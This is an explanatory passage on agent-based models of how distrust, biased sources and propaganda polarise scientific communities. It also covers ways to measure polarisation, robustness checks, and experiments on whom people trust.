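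In another experiment, 24 agents on a complete network first saw 80 rounds of evidence that fitted phlogiston. The evidence then changed to fit oxygen, but only four agents could see the change clearly. The other 20 received very weak evidence about gas and mass. These 20 came to favour oxygen almost completely when agents shared their support, but did not reach that level within the simulation's 600 rounds when support stayed private.

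The 20 agents switched more slowly when they shared only predictions than when they did not communicate at all, even though their predictions became slightly more accurate. This may be because the shared information improved their predictions under both theories, which would narrow the gap between the theories' scores. Agents who shared both predictions and support switched fastest, and the 20 agents predicted better than when they shared support alone.

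Sharing support has some of the same risks as testimony, because agents adopt each other's conclusions without seeing the evidence for them. In both experiments, the agents with the strongest support for a theory also had the best evidence, so sharing support spread the right theory. Hallgren and colleagues did not test what happens when the most confident group is wrong.

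## When distrust helps, and what could reduce polarisation

In the models of distrust so far, every report is honest, so agents who discount a colleague's results only lose information. Outside the models, some sources mislead people on purpose. O'Connor and Weatherall give the example of the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which the heads of major tobacco firms created in 1954, supposedly to investigate the health effects of smoking. The committee selectively shared misleading results, and people who received them could not easily tell it from an ordinary research body.

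### A source with inflated results

In 2015 Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner added an "intransigently biased agent" to a network of honest ones. O'Connor and Weatherall describe this agent as testing only the worse action, with an artificially inflated success rate. Its results tended to make the other agents' beliefs less accurate.

Suppose A succeeds 50% of the time and B 55%, and the agents have to estimate both rates. If they already knew A's rate, as in the basic model, inflated results for A could not mislead them. Honest agents have tested each action 1,000 times. The biased agent then reports 2,000 tests of A with a success rate of 60%. An agent who pools all the results will estimate A's rate at about 57% and switch to it. An agent who gives the biased reports less than half the weight of the honest ones will still prefer B.

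Holman and Bruner let their agents lower this weight. Whenever a report arrives, the agent runs a statistical test of how well it fits their current beliefs. If the result looks too improbable, the agent gives that source less weight from then on. This option made the agents' beliefs significantly more accurate.

Distrust did not protect everyone, because an agent's expectations depend on whom they have already heard from. Suppose Ann has heard mostly from honest colleagues and estimates A's success rate at .5, while Bob has heard mostly from the biased agent and estimates it at .6. The biased agent now reports 60 successes in 100 tests. Ann thinks a result that high had only about a 3% chance, so she trusts the biased agent less. Bob sees nothing unusual. When an honest colleague reports 50 successes in 100 tests, Bob thinks a result that low had only about a 3% chance, so he trusts the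 honest colleague less.

Agents like Bob can end up in a group that follows the biased agent, takes a different action from everyone else and hardly listens to anyone outside it. O'Connor and Weatherall count this as a kind of polarisation. Even so, the community as a whole was better off when agents could distrust others than when they couldn't.

Judging sources by their beliefs would be a poor defence against a biased agent who favoured A. Agents who favoured B would discount that agent's evidence, but agents who leaned towards A would trust it because the biased agent agreed with them.

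A source can also mislead people without inflating anything. Ferrari and colleagues describe a 2020 model by Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner in which a propagandist widely shares only the results that support one side. Even if B is better, some small studies will have more failures than successes by chance. Circulating only those studies could make B look worse than A, and a reader who checked each one would find nothing wrong with any of them.

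### Ignoring colleagues to keep options open

Even when everyone is honest, distrust can help by stopping a community from dropping an action too soon. Fazelpour and Steel's *Diversity, Trust and Conformity* divides agents into two social groups. The agents keep counts for two actions with success rates of .5 and .501, and test the one they prefer 1,000 times per round. They give results from their own group full weight and multiply results from the other group by a trust factor, w. When w is .1, 1,000 tests from the other group count as 100. Both groups are equally accurate, so the distrust is unjustified.

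On complete networks, communities with some distrust reached the right consensus within 3,000 rounds more often than communities with full trust. This was true even of communities that counted a batch of 1,000 outside tests as only 12.5, but those that counted it as 5 did worst of all.

As with the Zollman effect, distrust makes bad luck in one group less likely to stop everyone from testing the better action. The benefit was largest when the groups were about equal in size. On a cycle, where agents hear from few others anyway, distrust mostly just slowed learning.

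Moderate distrust slowed communities on complete networks only slightly. With ten agents and a w of .1, distrustful communities overtook fully trusting ones in fewer than 200 rounds. When w was .001, they were still behind after 20,000 rounds.

*Those Who Know Better* (Wu 2023) studies one-way distrust, in which a dominant group ignores a marginalised group's results while the marginalised group uses everyone's results. Otherwise, the agents follow the basic model on a complete network.

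The marginalised agents reached the truth more often and faster than the dominant ones. Unless the problem was easy, they also reached it more often than agents in a community where everybody listened to everybody. The dominant agents hear fewer results, so they are slower to abandon B when other agents' tests of it turn out badly by chance. They therefore keep testing B for longer, and the marginalised agents benefit from the extra results.

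The dominant group does worse because it ignores the marginalised group's evidence. When six of twelve agents are dominant, those six learn only from one another, so the upper limit on their risk of false consensus is 1/5, compared with 1/11 for twelve agents who all share. If the dominant group gives up on B while the marginalised group keeps testing it, the community splits permanently. The reverse split cannot last, because the marginalised agents would hear about the dominant group's successes. The community as a whole reached the truth less often and more slowly than one with full trust.

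When the dominant agents discounted the other group's results without ignoring them completely, both groups always reached the same answer. The community was slower than one with full trust, but sometimes more accurate. So both models suggest that partial distrust may help a community solve a hard problem, while near-total distrust harms it.

That is a weak argument for encouraging distrust. Wu objects that ignoring people because of their social group is unjust, and that people whose evidence is devalued have little reason to keep sharing it. If they stop, one group again learns nothing from the other. A community that wants to keep testing an unpopular option could fund people to test it, without requiring anyone to distrust a colleague.

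### Deciding whom to trust

A good rule for assigning trust would expose biased sources without cutting people off from honest colleagues who disagree with them. O'Connor and Weatherall discuss four candidates.

| Basis for trust | What the agent needs to know | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of belief | The source's credence | Agents ignore honest people who are right, and trust dishonest people who claim to agree with them |
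| Fit with expectations | Only the report and their own estimates | Agents who were misled early on reject honest results |
| Track record | Whether the source was right before | Luck can look like skill, and nobody may know the right answer |
| Agreement with other sources | Many independent results on the same action | Most sources may share the same error |

Jeffrey Barrett, Brian Skyrms and Aydin Mohseni modelled trust based on track records in 2019. As Douven and Kriegeskorte explain, each agent has an urn containing balls that stand for the other agents, themselves and nature. In every round, the agent draws a ball and either asks the agent it stands for or investigates directly. The agent then learns the truth and, if the source was right, puts the ball back with another like it. If the urn starts with ten different balls, one success raises a source's chance of being drawn next from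 10% to about 18%. Over time, poor investigators learn to consult better ones.

Douven and Kriegeskorte tested a version of this rule on real judgements. They used the probabilities that 376 Americans had assigned to 1,200 general knowledge claims, and created one simulated agent for each person. Each agent compared its answer to a claim with another agent's, and added a ball to its urn for whichever of them had been closer to the truth. After 1,000 rounds of a typical simulation, how often others consulted an agent correlated at about .81 with how many claims that agent had classified correctly. Agents identified the best informants faster when they pooled their urns into a shared reputation.

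Their agents also kept some "dead wood", meaning informants who had been lucky on a few claims but were worse than the agent overall. Huang's *Track Records* questions this approach with a model in which early luck causes more trouble. Her agents estimate how often a coin lands heads. Each agent can see everyone's record, and combines their own tosses with the average opinion of the agents who have predicted best so far.

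Agents who moved towards the opinions of those with the best prediction records ended up less accurate than agents who relied on their own coin tosses alone. At first the best records belonged to agents who had been lucky, and everyone moved towards their opinions. Once opinions were similar, the records could no longer show who was better. For example, if the coin lands heads 70% of the time and two agents estimate 70% and 72%, it would take more than 8,000 tosses for the first agent's predictions to be clearly better.

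Accuracy improved greatly when agents waited for 50 tosses before consulting anyone, and a little when half of them chose their informants at random. Huang points out that communities often cannot wait that long, and that nobody wants to consult people at random. She thinks earlier models had better results partly because their agents learn slowly whom to trust, so good and bad luck have time to average out.

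Track records are hard to use in a polarised dispute because the two sides disagree about who has been right. Doctors who disagree about Lyme disease could compare their colleagues' records on other diseases, but a colleague who is reliable on those may still be wrong about Lyme.

Judging a source by its agreement with others avoids this problem, since an agent can compare results without knowing the right answer. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest that scientists could distrust a source whose data persistently differ from most other people's. If ten agents each test A 1,000 times and nine find success rates near 50%, a report of 60% stands out because it is more than six standard deviations from what honest tests would produce. A single report of 51% would not stand out, but if the same source kept reporting 51%, the difference would be clear after about 40 batches of 1,000 tests.

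This rule would not make Jill distrust Ian for believing in B, as long as other people who tested B got similar results. But it needs several independent testers, and in a divided community only the believers test B. It would also make people distrust honest researchers who are right when the majority is wrong, as Warren and Marshall were about stomach ulcers. O'Connor and Weatherall did not simulate the rule, so its effect on polarisation is a guess, but it is the most promising of the four for exposing a single biased source.

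### Can a neutral party reach both sides?

To remedy the Lyme dispute, O'Connor and Weatherall also propose that a neutral party, such as a group of independent researchers convened through the National Science Foundation, could review the evidence. Researchers who distrust the other side might still listen to someone whose beliefs are closer to their own.

Their trust function shows when this could work. An agent listens to anyone whose credence is less than 1/m away. Suppose the believers are at almost 1 and the sceptics have a credence of c. To reach both, the neutral party needs a credence s that satisfies:

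1 − 1/m < s < c + 1/m

Such a value exists only if the two sides are less than 2/m apart. A neutral party can therefore bridge at most twice the distance the sides can bridge by themselves.

| m | Credences that reach believers and a sceptic at .1 | Credences that reach believers and a sceptic at .3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | .33 to .77 | .33 to .97 |
| 2 | .50 to .60 | .50 to .80 |
| 2.5 | None | .60 to .70 |
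| 3 | None | None |

A sceptic may also listen to a neutral party without being persuaded much. Suppose m is 2, the neutral party starts at .55, and its review contains overwhelming evidence for B. A sceptic at .3 accepts half of the change that the evidence supports and rises to .65, which is enough to start testing B. A sceptic at .1 accepts only a tenth of it and rises to .19. By then the neutral party's own evidence has made it almost certain that B is better, so this sceptic will ignore its next report.

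Reviewers who respond to evidence therefore do not stay neutral. The problem is worse if a review states its conclusion, because readers can then judge the reviewers by their current beliefs. Another reason for doubt is that the larger communities in O'Connor and Weatherall's own simulations usually started with plenty of moderates, yet many of these communities still split once the moderates had moved to one side or stopped learning.

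An intermediary has a better chance of reducing polarisation if people trust them for something other than their opinion on the disputed question. Wu suggests that a third "bridge" group might prevent permanent splits in her model, where trust depends on group membership, which does not change when someone learns that option B is better.

Shared beliefs on other subjects could have a similar effect. In Weatherall and O'Connor's model with two questions, when m is 1, a sceptic with credences of .1 and 0 ignores a believer with credences of 1 and 1, who is about 1.35 away. A believer with credences of 1 and 0 is only .9 away and can gradually change the sceptic's mind. In a community with two factions, the best person to persuade the sceptics may be a convert who still agrees with them about everything else.

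Sceptics could also run the tests themselves, since agents in these models always trust their own results. If B succeeds 60% of the time, a sceptic with a credence of .1 would need about 30 tests on average to get above .5, however much they distrusted others. In practice, this might be a randomised trial that both camps design and run together. Such a trial seems a better remedy than a review when distrust is severe, though it is slower and more expensive.

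None of these remedies would help much with critics who accept the figures from the Lyme trials but think the participants were unlike ordinary patients. A biased source could also pose as the neutral party, as the tobacco committee did.

### From scientists to the public

Most people cannot test a scientific claim themselves, so their beliefs depend on scientists' results and on whether they trust the scientists. Ferrari and colleagues model this with 20 scientists and 20 citizens. The scientists follow the basic model. The citizens all start out favouring A, run no tests, and receive every scientist's results through a "rapporteur". Both groups may have affinity bias, and its strength, α, works much like m.

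Without the bias, citizens were more likely to favour B when the scientists had fewer links to each other. When the scientists did not communicate at all, fewer than half of them ended up favouring B, but all the citizens did. Some isolated scientists gave up on B, but the others kept testing and the citizens saw all their results. Closely linked scientists are more likely to stop testing together, which leaves the citizens with no new evidence.

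When α was 2, few networks led more than half of the citizens to favour B. The best ones were moderately connected, with a clustering coefficient (a measure of how often an agent's neighbours are linked to each other) of about 0.6. According to Ferrari and colleagues, these networks balance two problems, because poorly connected scientists hear too little to correct their mistakes and closely connected ones spread misleading results too quickly. When α was 4, only about a quarter of citizens ended up favouring B, even on the best networks.

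The exact figure of .6 is not a useful target for science policy. Ferrari and colleagues give a cycle a clustering coefficient of .5, but by the usual definition a cycle of 20 agents has a coefficient of 0, so their scale may not match the one other researchers use.

The trust threshold probably explains much of the citizens' resistance. They all start below .5, so when α is 2, only scientists who are still unsure can persuade them. Such scientists become rarer as the evidence for B builds up.

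Ferrari and colleagues' formula also leaves out a factor from O'Connor and Weatherall's version, so a citizen who is far enough from a scientist goes beyond ignoring the reported result and becomes certain that it did not happen. Suppose a scientist at .9 reports four successes in five tests, and B's success rate is .55. A citizen at .3 who trusted the scientist would rise to .44, but with α at 2 the citizen falls to .28, a mild form of anti-updating. This seems to matter little, since Ferrari and colleagues found only slight differences when they used the original formula.

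Two proposed ways to improve public understanding in a biased society are to hire more scientists and to connect them moderately. However, adding scientists mainly helped other scientists, and the share of citizens who favoured B never rose above half.

Within the model, it would work better if the rapporteur published results without revealing what the scientists who produced them believe. Citizens discount a result only because they know those beliefs, so without that information biased citizens would have no basis for distrust and would update like unbiased ones. Real readers would then have to decide whether to trust the rapporteur, and they would find it harder to spot a source like the tobacco committee.

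## Measuring polarisation and checking that a result holds up

To report how often distrust divides a community, a modeller needs a rule for when it counts as divided. O'Connor and Weatherall count a run as polarised when some agents have credences above .99 and all the others have credences of .5 or below and are too far from the first group to learn from its results. That distance ensures that the split will last. But the rule sets no minimum size for either group, so a single dissenter is enough to make a run count as polarised.

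Suppose m is 2 and there are two communities of ten. In the first, nine agents have a credence of .995 and one has .3. In the second, five agents have a credence of .995 and five have .3. The sceptics ignore the believers in both communities, so both count as polarised, though most people would describe the first as a consensus with one holdout. The range (the highest credence minus the lowest) is .695 in both. The variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is about .043 in the first and .121 in the second.

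O'Connor and Weatherall acknowledge that real polarisation may require more evenly sized groups, but they did not want to choose an arbitrary cut-off. The lack of a cut-off affects how we should read their finding that larger communities polarise slightly more often. Suppose, as a simplification, that each agent independently has a 5% chance of becoming a permanent sceptic.

| Agents | Chance of at least one sceptic | Chance that at least a fifth are sceptics |
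|---|---|---|
| 6 | 26% | 3% |
| 20 | 64% | 2% |

The larger community is much more likely to count as polarised under O'Connor and Weatherall's rule and slightly less likely under the stricter one, although the average share of sceptics is 5% in both communities. A modeller can avoid choosing a cut-off by reporting the size of the minority in each run. The average alone is less informative because different patterns can produce the same figure. In communities of ten, an average minority of 20% could mean two dissenters in every run, or one dissenter in three-quarters of the runs and an even split in the rest.

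### Nine measures

Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Polarization*, distinguish nine things that researchers call polarisation and suggest a way to measure each.

| Measure | Procedure | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | Subtract the lowest credence from the highest | How far apart are the most extreme people? |
| Dispersion | Average everyone's distance from the mean credence | How much do people differ overall? |
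| Coverage | Divide the scale into equal bins and find the share that are empty | How much of the range of opinion does nobody hold? |
| Regionalisation | Count the empty stretches between occupied bins | How many gaps are there? |
| Community fracturing | Count the groups | How many camps are there? |
| Distinctness | Measure how little the groups' credences overlap | Is anyone left in the middle? |
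| Group divergence | Find the distance between the groups' mean credences | How far apart are typical members? |
| Group consensus | Average everyone's distance from their own group's mean (smaller means more polarised) | How united is each camp? |
| Size parity | Compare the sizes of the groups (closer means more polarised) | Is this an even split or a few dissenters? |

Only two of the nine measures differ between the communities in the example. Dispersion is about .13 in the first community and .35 in the second, and the groups differ in size by eight agents in the first but are equal in size in the second.

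Group consensus is useful for comparing the two kinds of distrust. When agents ignore distant colleagues, five sceptics might end up at .05, .15, .25, .35 and .45, an average of .12 from their mean. When agents anti-update, all five end up close to 0 and this distance almost disappears. Bramson and colleagues think group consensus is also the main sense in which the US Congress has polarised. Republicans voted with their party about 65% of the time under Nixon and Ford and 90% between 2001 and 2004, although the party lines had not moved much.

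A community can become more polarised by one measure and less polarised by another. In Hegselmann and Krause's averaging model, for example, the four agents who started at .1, .3, .7 and .9 ended up in pairs at .2 and .8. The spread fell from .8 to .6, so by that measure they are less polarised. But each pair now agrees completely, so by group consensus they are more polarised.

Some of the nine measures describe only part of a pattern and are hard to interpret alone. *Minimal Effort to Consensus (MEC) polarization measure* (2026) sets out two standard conditions for a measure of polarisation. The measure should be zero when everyone agrees, and at its maximum when half the population is at each extreme. Variance meets both conditions. Coverage fails the first, because a community in complete agreement leaves more bins empty than a divided one. Regionalisation fails the second, because three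 clusters have more gaps between them than two. Spread meets both, but it is also at its maximum when one person in a thousand is at the opposite extreme from everyone else.

The last five measures require the modeller to identify the groups first. The modeller can divide agents at low points in the distribution of credences or by something external, such as party membership. Grouping agents by the action they take is natural in bandit models, but it puts agents with credences of .49 and .51 in different groups.

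### Testing for two peaks

Political scientists often look for bimodality, meaning two peaks in the distribution of opinion. Bramson and colleagues note that this combines several of their nine senses of polarisation. Two common statistics for detecting bimodality give opposite results for the case of the lone dissenter.

The bimodality coefficient, in its simplest form, is:

(skewness² + 1) / kurtosis

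The bimodality coefficient is calculated from a distribution's skewness, which measures how lopsided it is, and its kurtosis, which measures how much extreme values contribute to it. The coefficient reaches its maximum of 1 whenever a community holds exactly two opinions, whether the split is even or nine to one. *Quantifying Polarization* (2025) found that, in artificial data, the coefficient often classified lopsided distributions with a single peak as strongly bimodal. It could therefore exaggerate the division in disputes where one side is much larger, such as the one over vaccines.

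The other statistic is the m-value, which is unrelated to the distrust multiplier. It is the sum of the sizes of the changes in height from each bar to the next in a bar chart of the credences, including the rise from zero at the start and the fall to zero at the end, divided by the height of the tallest bar. A single peak gives 2 and two equal peaks give 4. The nine-to-one community scores 2.2, below the threshold of about 2.4 that Burattini Freire and colleagues cite for bimodality, and the evenly split one scores 4. Two tight clusters reach this threshold only if the smaller is at least a fifth the size of the larger.

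A modeller can't detect factionalisation by applying either statistic to one question at a time. For example, two communities could each be evenly split on vaccines and on gun control, but in one the people who agree about vaccines also agree about gun control, while in the other the two divisions are unrelated. Burattini Freire and colleagues therefore consider the m-value only a partial diagnostic for agents with several connected beliefs. A modeller also needs to measure the correlation between the answers, as Weatherall and O'Connor did.

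The review *Opinion dynamics* advises researchers to state which aspect of polarisation they are measuring. For a bandit model, the most informative things to report are probably the size of the minority, the distance between the groups' mean credences, and whether any sceptic can still learn from a believer.

### Different settings and trust functions

After choosing a measure, the modeller needs to check whether the result depends on details that should not matter. Šešelja (2022), in *What Kind of Explanations Do We Get from Agent-Based Models*, distinguishes two ways to do this. The modeller can change parameter values, such as the number of agents, which is called sensitivity analysis, or change the model's assumptions, such as how agents decide whom to trust, which is called derivational robustness analysis.

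The PolyGraphs project, which the philosopher Brian Ball helps to run at Northeastern University London, measured polarisation and checked the claim that distrust slows agreement. Its paper *Ignorance in Social Networks* compares fully trusting agents with agents who discard a share of each report's effect, equal to d², d or √d, where d is the distance between the two agents' credences. At a distance of .9, the listener's credence moves 19%, 10% or 5% as far as it would under full trust. Influence never reaches zero under these rules, so permanent splits are impossible.

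The table shows the average number of rounds that complete networks took to reach the truth, with 64 tests per agent in each round.

| Agents | Success rate of B | Full trust | Discard d² | Discard d | Discard √d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | .501 | 1,287 | 1,955 | 3,233 | 7,499 |
| 16 | .51 | 14 | 19 | 59 | 9,962 |
| 64 | .501 | 419 | 688 | 1,575 | 2,987 |
| 64 | .51 | 5 | 6 | 13 | 22 |

More distrust meant a longer delay in every row and in the four settings with 16 tests per round. This is good evidence that the slowdown does not depend on a single formula or level of difficulty.

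The average of 9,962 rounds is suspicious, however, because the same kind of community took an average of only 228 rounds with a quarter as many tests per round. If 98 of the 99 runs had taken about 228 rounds, a single run of some 960,000 rounds would be enough to produce the higher average. A median would have given a better idea of a typical run. The main finding does not depend on the average, because the paper's statistical test ranks the runs by length. If we pair each of these distrustful runs with each fully trusting one, the distrustful run took longer in about 91% of pairs.

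Changing the trust function can matter more for whether a split becomes permanent. Under O'Connor and Weatherall's main formula, agents ignore anyone at a distance d greater than 1/m, whatever the size of the study. Their exponential version sets the listener's credence that the result occurred to e^(−m × d), and a report has no influence once this falls to the listener's prior probability for the result. Because any exact result is less probable in a larger study, larger studies can influence agents who are further away.

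Suppose m is 3, B's success rate is .6, and a sceptic at .3 hears from a believer who is almost certain. Under the main formula, the sceptic ignores every report. Under the exponential one, a report of six successes in ten moves the sceptic slightly in the wrong direction, but a report of 60 in 100 produces about a tenth of the change that full trust would. Although both functions produce the same general pattern, the level of distrust at which communities split may differ.

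Trying many settings also shows where a result stops holding, as Rosenstock and colleagues found for the Zollman effect. In O'Connor and Weatherall's model of distrust, the graph of polarisation against m is more informative than the overall figure of 50%.

### Other networks

O'Connor and Weatherall used only complete networks, so their simulations don't show how often distrust divides communities of other shapes. A sceptic on a sparse network gets stuck once the believers they are linked to can no longer persuade them, which should happen more easily than on a complete network. But the believers also see less evidence and become certain more slowly, which could leave more time to persuade the sceptic. It would take further simulations to find out which effect is larger.

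The PolyGraphs results on network shape do not settle this, because those agents trusted each other completely. Among similarly sparse networks of 64 agents, rings in which the modellers had moved some links at random took 120,596 rounds on average, longer than stars or cycles.

In some denser networks, communities also took longer when agents differed more in how many neighbours they had. This difference accounted for only about 6% of the variation in run length, so it is a poor predictor of a particular community's speed.

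### A long enough run

A community that has not agreed by the end of a simulation may be permanently split or may just need more rounds. In Ball, Koliousis and colleagues' *Misinformation and higher-order evidence* (2024), 64 agents on a complete network tried to find the better action. When all of them reported honestly and trusted each other, nine runs in ten finished within 657 rounds. When about three quarters of the agents reported the opposite of what they saw, fewer than a quarter of runs finished in that time. Some of the project's runs reached the limit of 20,000 rounds without consensus.

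A modeller who had stopped at 657 rounds and called every unfinished run polarised would have greatly overestimated polarisation. Raising the limit helps, but some runs may outlast any limit. Where possible, it is better to check, as O'Connor and Weatherall do, whether any believer can still influence a sceptic. The run is unfinished as long as one can, and once none can, further rounds are very unlikely to make a difference.

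Even a split that passes this check is not strictly permanent, since a long enough run of unlucky results could make the believers doubt B again. Weatherall and O'Connor therefore require disagreement to be at least approximately stable before they call it polarisation.

### Independent code

Verification means checking that a program does what its author intended. A modeller can repeat a simulation many times without noticing a bug, because the bug is present in every run. Šešelja mentions a well-known case in which other researchers later found an error in the code of Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon's 2009 model of how scientists divide up their work.

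Errors are easier to find when the code is public. The catalogue of CoMSES, a network of computational modellers, lists no code for O'Connor and Weatherall's paper, but the PolyGraphs team wrote its own program, and Ball (2023) describes the framework as open source in *The PolyGraphs Project*. When m was 1, the team found that distrust made communities 2.4 to 4.2 times slower, depending on the setting. O'Connor and Weatherall had reported a factor of two or three with smaller communities and an easier problem, so the two programs agree reasonably well.

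A rebuilt model can confirm that a result follows from the assumptions, as Davis's version did for factionalisation. It does not test the assumptions, because the second programmer copies them from the original model.

### What a highly idealised model can establish

O'Connor and Weatherall claim that their model shows how a situation like the Lyme dispute could arise. Philosophers call this a how-possibly explanation, in contrast to a how-actually explanation of what did happen. Conor Mayo-Wilson and Kevin Zollman argued in 2021 that a model built to show that something is possible may not need testing against data, and that a plausible argument and a simplified historical example can be enough.

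A single model is enough when the aim is to refute a claim that something is impossible. For example, a model in which honest agents stay divided shows that a lasting split need not involve bad faith, even if the model is unrealistic in other ways.

Frey and Šešelja object that showing that something is possible may teach us nothing about the world. They borrow an example from Paul Pfleiderer, who imagines a model of drinking that leaves out liver disease, drink-driving, lost jobs and every other consequence except a pleasant buzz. In this model, the best policy is to drink every waking hour. The conclusion follows from the assumptions but is no guide to how much anyone should drink. When a model changes so many things at once, we cannot tell what would happen if only one of them were different.

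Šešelja's later paper distinguishes three kinds of explanation, which we can use to assess how far a model has progressed. We can apply them to distrust as follows.

| Kind of explanation | What a modeller could claim |
|---|---|
| Epistemically opaque how-possibly | Distrust could divide a community, but we don't know under what conditions |
| Causal how-possibly | Distrust could divide a community under these stated conditions, whether or not a particular community meets them |
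| How-actually | These conditions held among Lyme researchers, and distrust divided them |

She thinks that highly idealised models usually start in the first row. Robustness checks can move them towards the second by showing which conditions matter. Her example is the Zollman effect, which later work restricted to hard problems in communities with no other source of diversity. The distrust model is now close to the second row too. We know that the split requires sceptics who do not test B themselves, and believers whose influence on them falls to zero or nearly zero. We know less about other networks. To move the model to the third row, researchers would need evidence about the people in the dispute.

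Šešelja also follows N. Emrah Aydinonat and colleagues, who recommend judging a model together with the later models that build on it. Agreement across a family of models can show that a result does not come from one peculiar simplification. O'Connor and Weatherall describe their model as a robustness check on earlier work because it produces splits much as the averaging models do, but among agents who gather evidence.

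That is stronger support than one model could give, but only for the conditional claim that a split can last if influence disappears as people's beliefs grow further apart. All of the models assume that influence does disappear in this way, so their agreement is not evidence that it happens among real people. Šešelja warns more generally that a result may survive every check and still depend on an assumption that nobody has varied.

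Such models have uses besides explanation. In *Computational Philosophy*, Ball, Koliousis and colleagues (2024) say that their project aims more at normative and interpretive questions than at prediction. One such question is whether it is reasonable to discount evidence as these agents do, given what happens to a community if everyone does so.

### A checklist for reading a published model

1. What did the modeller count as polarisation, and would one dissenter be enough?
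2. Does the paper report the size of the minority and the distance between the groups, or only the percentage of runs that split?
3. Could the split still end? If the simulation stopped after a fixed number of rounds, look for a reason to think that more rounds would not have changed the outcome.
4. Which settings produce the result, and do they resemble the case the paper discusses?
5. Does the result survive a different trust function and a different network?
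6. Is the code public, and has anyone reproduced the result with their own?
7. What do all the models that support the result assume, and is there evidence for it from outside the models?

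## Testing the models against people

The models of distrust all assume that people influence each other less as their beliefs move apart. Zollman describes two ways to test such a model. Researchers can check whether individuals follow the rule the modeller gave the agents, or whether groups form the pattern the model predicts.

A model can correctly predict what a group will do even if the group's members do not follow the model's rule. In experiments on "information cascades", people receive private clues, such as a few marbles drawn from a bag, and announce in turn which colour they think is more common. If the first few people announce red, a Bayesian who drew mostly blue should often announce red too, and later people then learn almost nothing from that announcement. Zollman reports that groups largely did what the theory predicts and wasted some of the information they held. But some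 individuals departed from the theory by sticking with their own clue when they should have followed the others, and some by giving too much weight to late announcements.

### Trusting people who agree

Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, report nine online experiments with 360 people. Participants made a judgement, such as whether a historical event happened before or after a given year, and then saw a computerised adviser's answer. After trying two advisers, they could choose which one to hear from. The table shows how often they chose the first adviser named in each row on the date questions. With no preference, the figure would be 50%.

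| Choice of adviser | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate over less accurate | 45% | 67% |
| More agreeable over less agreeable | 63% | 52% |
| Accurate over agreeable | 49% | 83% |

People who never learned the right answers tended to choose advisers who agreed with them, while people who learned them chose accurate advisers. Each percentage is based on only 28 to 39 people, and the difference between 63% and 52% could be due to chance.

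Choosing an adviser who tends to agree with you can be sensible. Suppose you are right 71% of the time and your mistakes are independent of the advisers'. An adviser who is right 80% of the time will agree with you on 63% of questions, and one who is right 60% of the time will agree on 54%, so the one who agrees more often is also the better adviser. But if you are right only 30% of the time, the figures become 38% and 46%, and the worse adviser agrees with you more often. Permanent sceptics in O'Connor and Weatherall's model are in a similar position, because they are wrong about B and never test it.

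The advisers in these experiments gave opinions rather than test results, and participants judged them on many past answers. The findings therefore give more direct support to Laputa's assumption that trust grows with agreement than to a rule based on the distance between two credences.

### Distrust that carries over to other subjects

Marks and colleagues tested whether political disagreement reduces trust on an unrelated task. Participants classified coloured shapes as "blaps" or "not blaps" and said whether they agreed with political statements. They saw how four sources answered both kinds of question. Two sources agreed with the participant about politics 80% of the time, and two did so 20% of the time. In each pair, one source classified 80% of the shapes correctly and the other 50%. Participants believed the sources were other people, but all four were computer programs.

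The table shows the results of the first experiment, which had 97 participants. Participants with no preference would have chosen each source 25% of the time.

| Source | How often participants chose it | Average competence rating | How often participants switched when it disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar politics, 80% right | 33% | 75 | 62% |
| Similar politics, 50% right | 30% | 69 | 57% |
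| Different politics, 80% right | 24% | 63 | 58% |
| Different politics, 50% right | 13% | 56 | 42% |

Participants gave higher ratings to a like-minded source that was guessing than to an accurate source with different politics. The ratings followed the same pattern in a second experiment with 101 people. Participants again chose like-minded sources more often, but their preference for the like-minded guesser over the accurate source with different politics was no longer statistically clear.

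This supports the idea behind Weatherall and O'Connor's model with several questions, in which disagreement about one question reduces trust on another. But participants discounted their opponents far less than the model's most distrustful agents do. When they chose to hear from the accurate source with different politics and it disagreed with them, they changed their answer 58% of the time.

Zhang and Rand (2023), in *Sincere or motivated?*, rewarded participants for correctly judging whether non-political news headlines were accurate, and still found a partisan bias in how Democratic participants took advice.

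Experience can reduce this bias. In the three experiments of *Facts Over Partisanship*, participants repeatedly received messages from sources in their own party or the other one, along with feedback that showed which sources were reliable. They gave more weight to their own party at first, but the bias later shrank or even reversed. They had more trouble learning whom to trust when the sources' reliability was more uncertain.

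*Evidence resistance in polarized information environments* reports two experiments in which 735 people judged political headlines from a reliable and an unreliable source, and saw a fact-check after each judgement. They updated their beliefs about the headlines roughly in line with Bayes' rule. Their trust in the sources was more resistant to change, particularly when the sources had partisan labels or the fact-check went against the participant's politics.

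O'Connor and Weatherall's agents never adjust their trust in a colleague based on that colleague's track record, so the model probably exaggerates how long distrust would last where people get clear feedback. It may be more accurate for a dispute like the one over Lyme disease, where the two sides do not agree on who or what could settle the question.

### Whether influence ever falls to zero

A permanent split requires believers to lose all influence over sceptics. *How does explicit reliability guide choices?* (Ota, Ciston and colleagues, 2026) found that people have trouble ignoring even a source they know to be worthless. In five experiments, 140 people saw sequences of six red or blue squares and had to work out which colour was correct. A label above each square gave the probability that its source was right.

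A source that is right 50% of the time carries no information, but participants still leaned towards the colour it showed. The researchers estimated that participants treated it as if it were right between 54% and 62% of the time. A source that is right 35% of the time is as useful as one that is right 65% of the time, as long as people believe the opposite of what it shows. Participants did treat such sources as evidence for the opposite colour, but too weakly. In one comparison, the 35% source had about two-fifths as much influence as the 65% source.

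If people cannot fully ignore a source labelled as worthless, they may not fully ignore a colleague just for disagreeing with them. However, they may find a known opponent easier to dismiss than an anonymous coloured square.

People can also learn from a source they distrust. *Just the Facts* (2026) examines conversations in which an AI system presents evidence against a conspiracy theory that the participant believes. Among people whose trust in AI was one standard deviation below average, the conversations still reduced belief by 10.7 points on a 100-point scale. But these participants could assess the facts and arguments themselves, while Jill has only Ian's report of how many of his patients recovered.

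The credibility of a source may influence people's beliefs less than how surprising its message is. Bronnikov, Tsakas and colleagues (2025) gave participants identical information about the likely outcome of the 2024 US presidential election but attributed it to different sources. How much participants changed their beliefs depended mainly on how surprising the information was.

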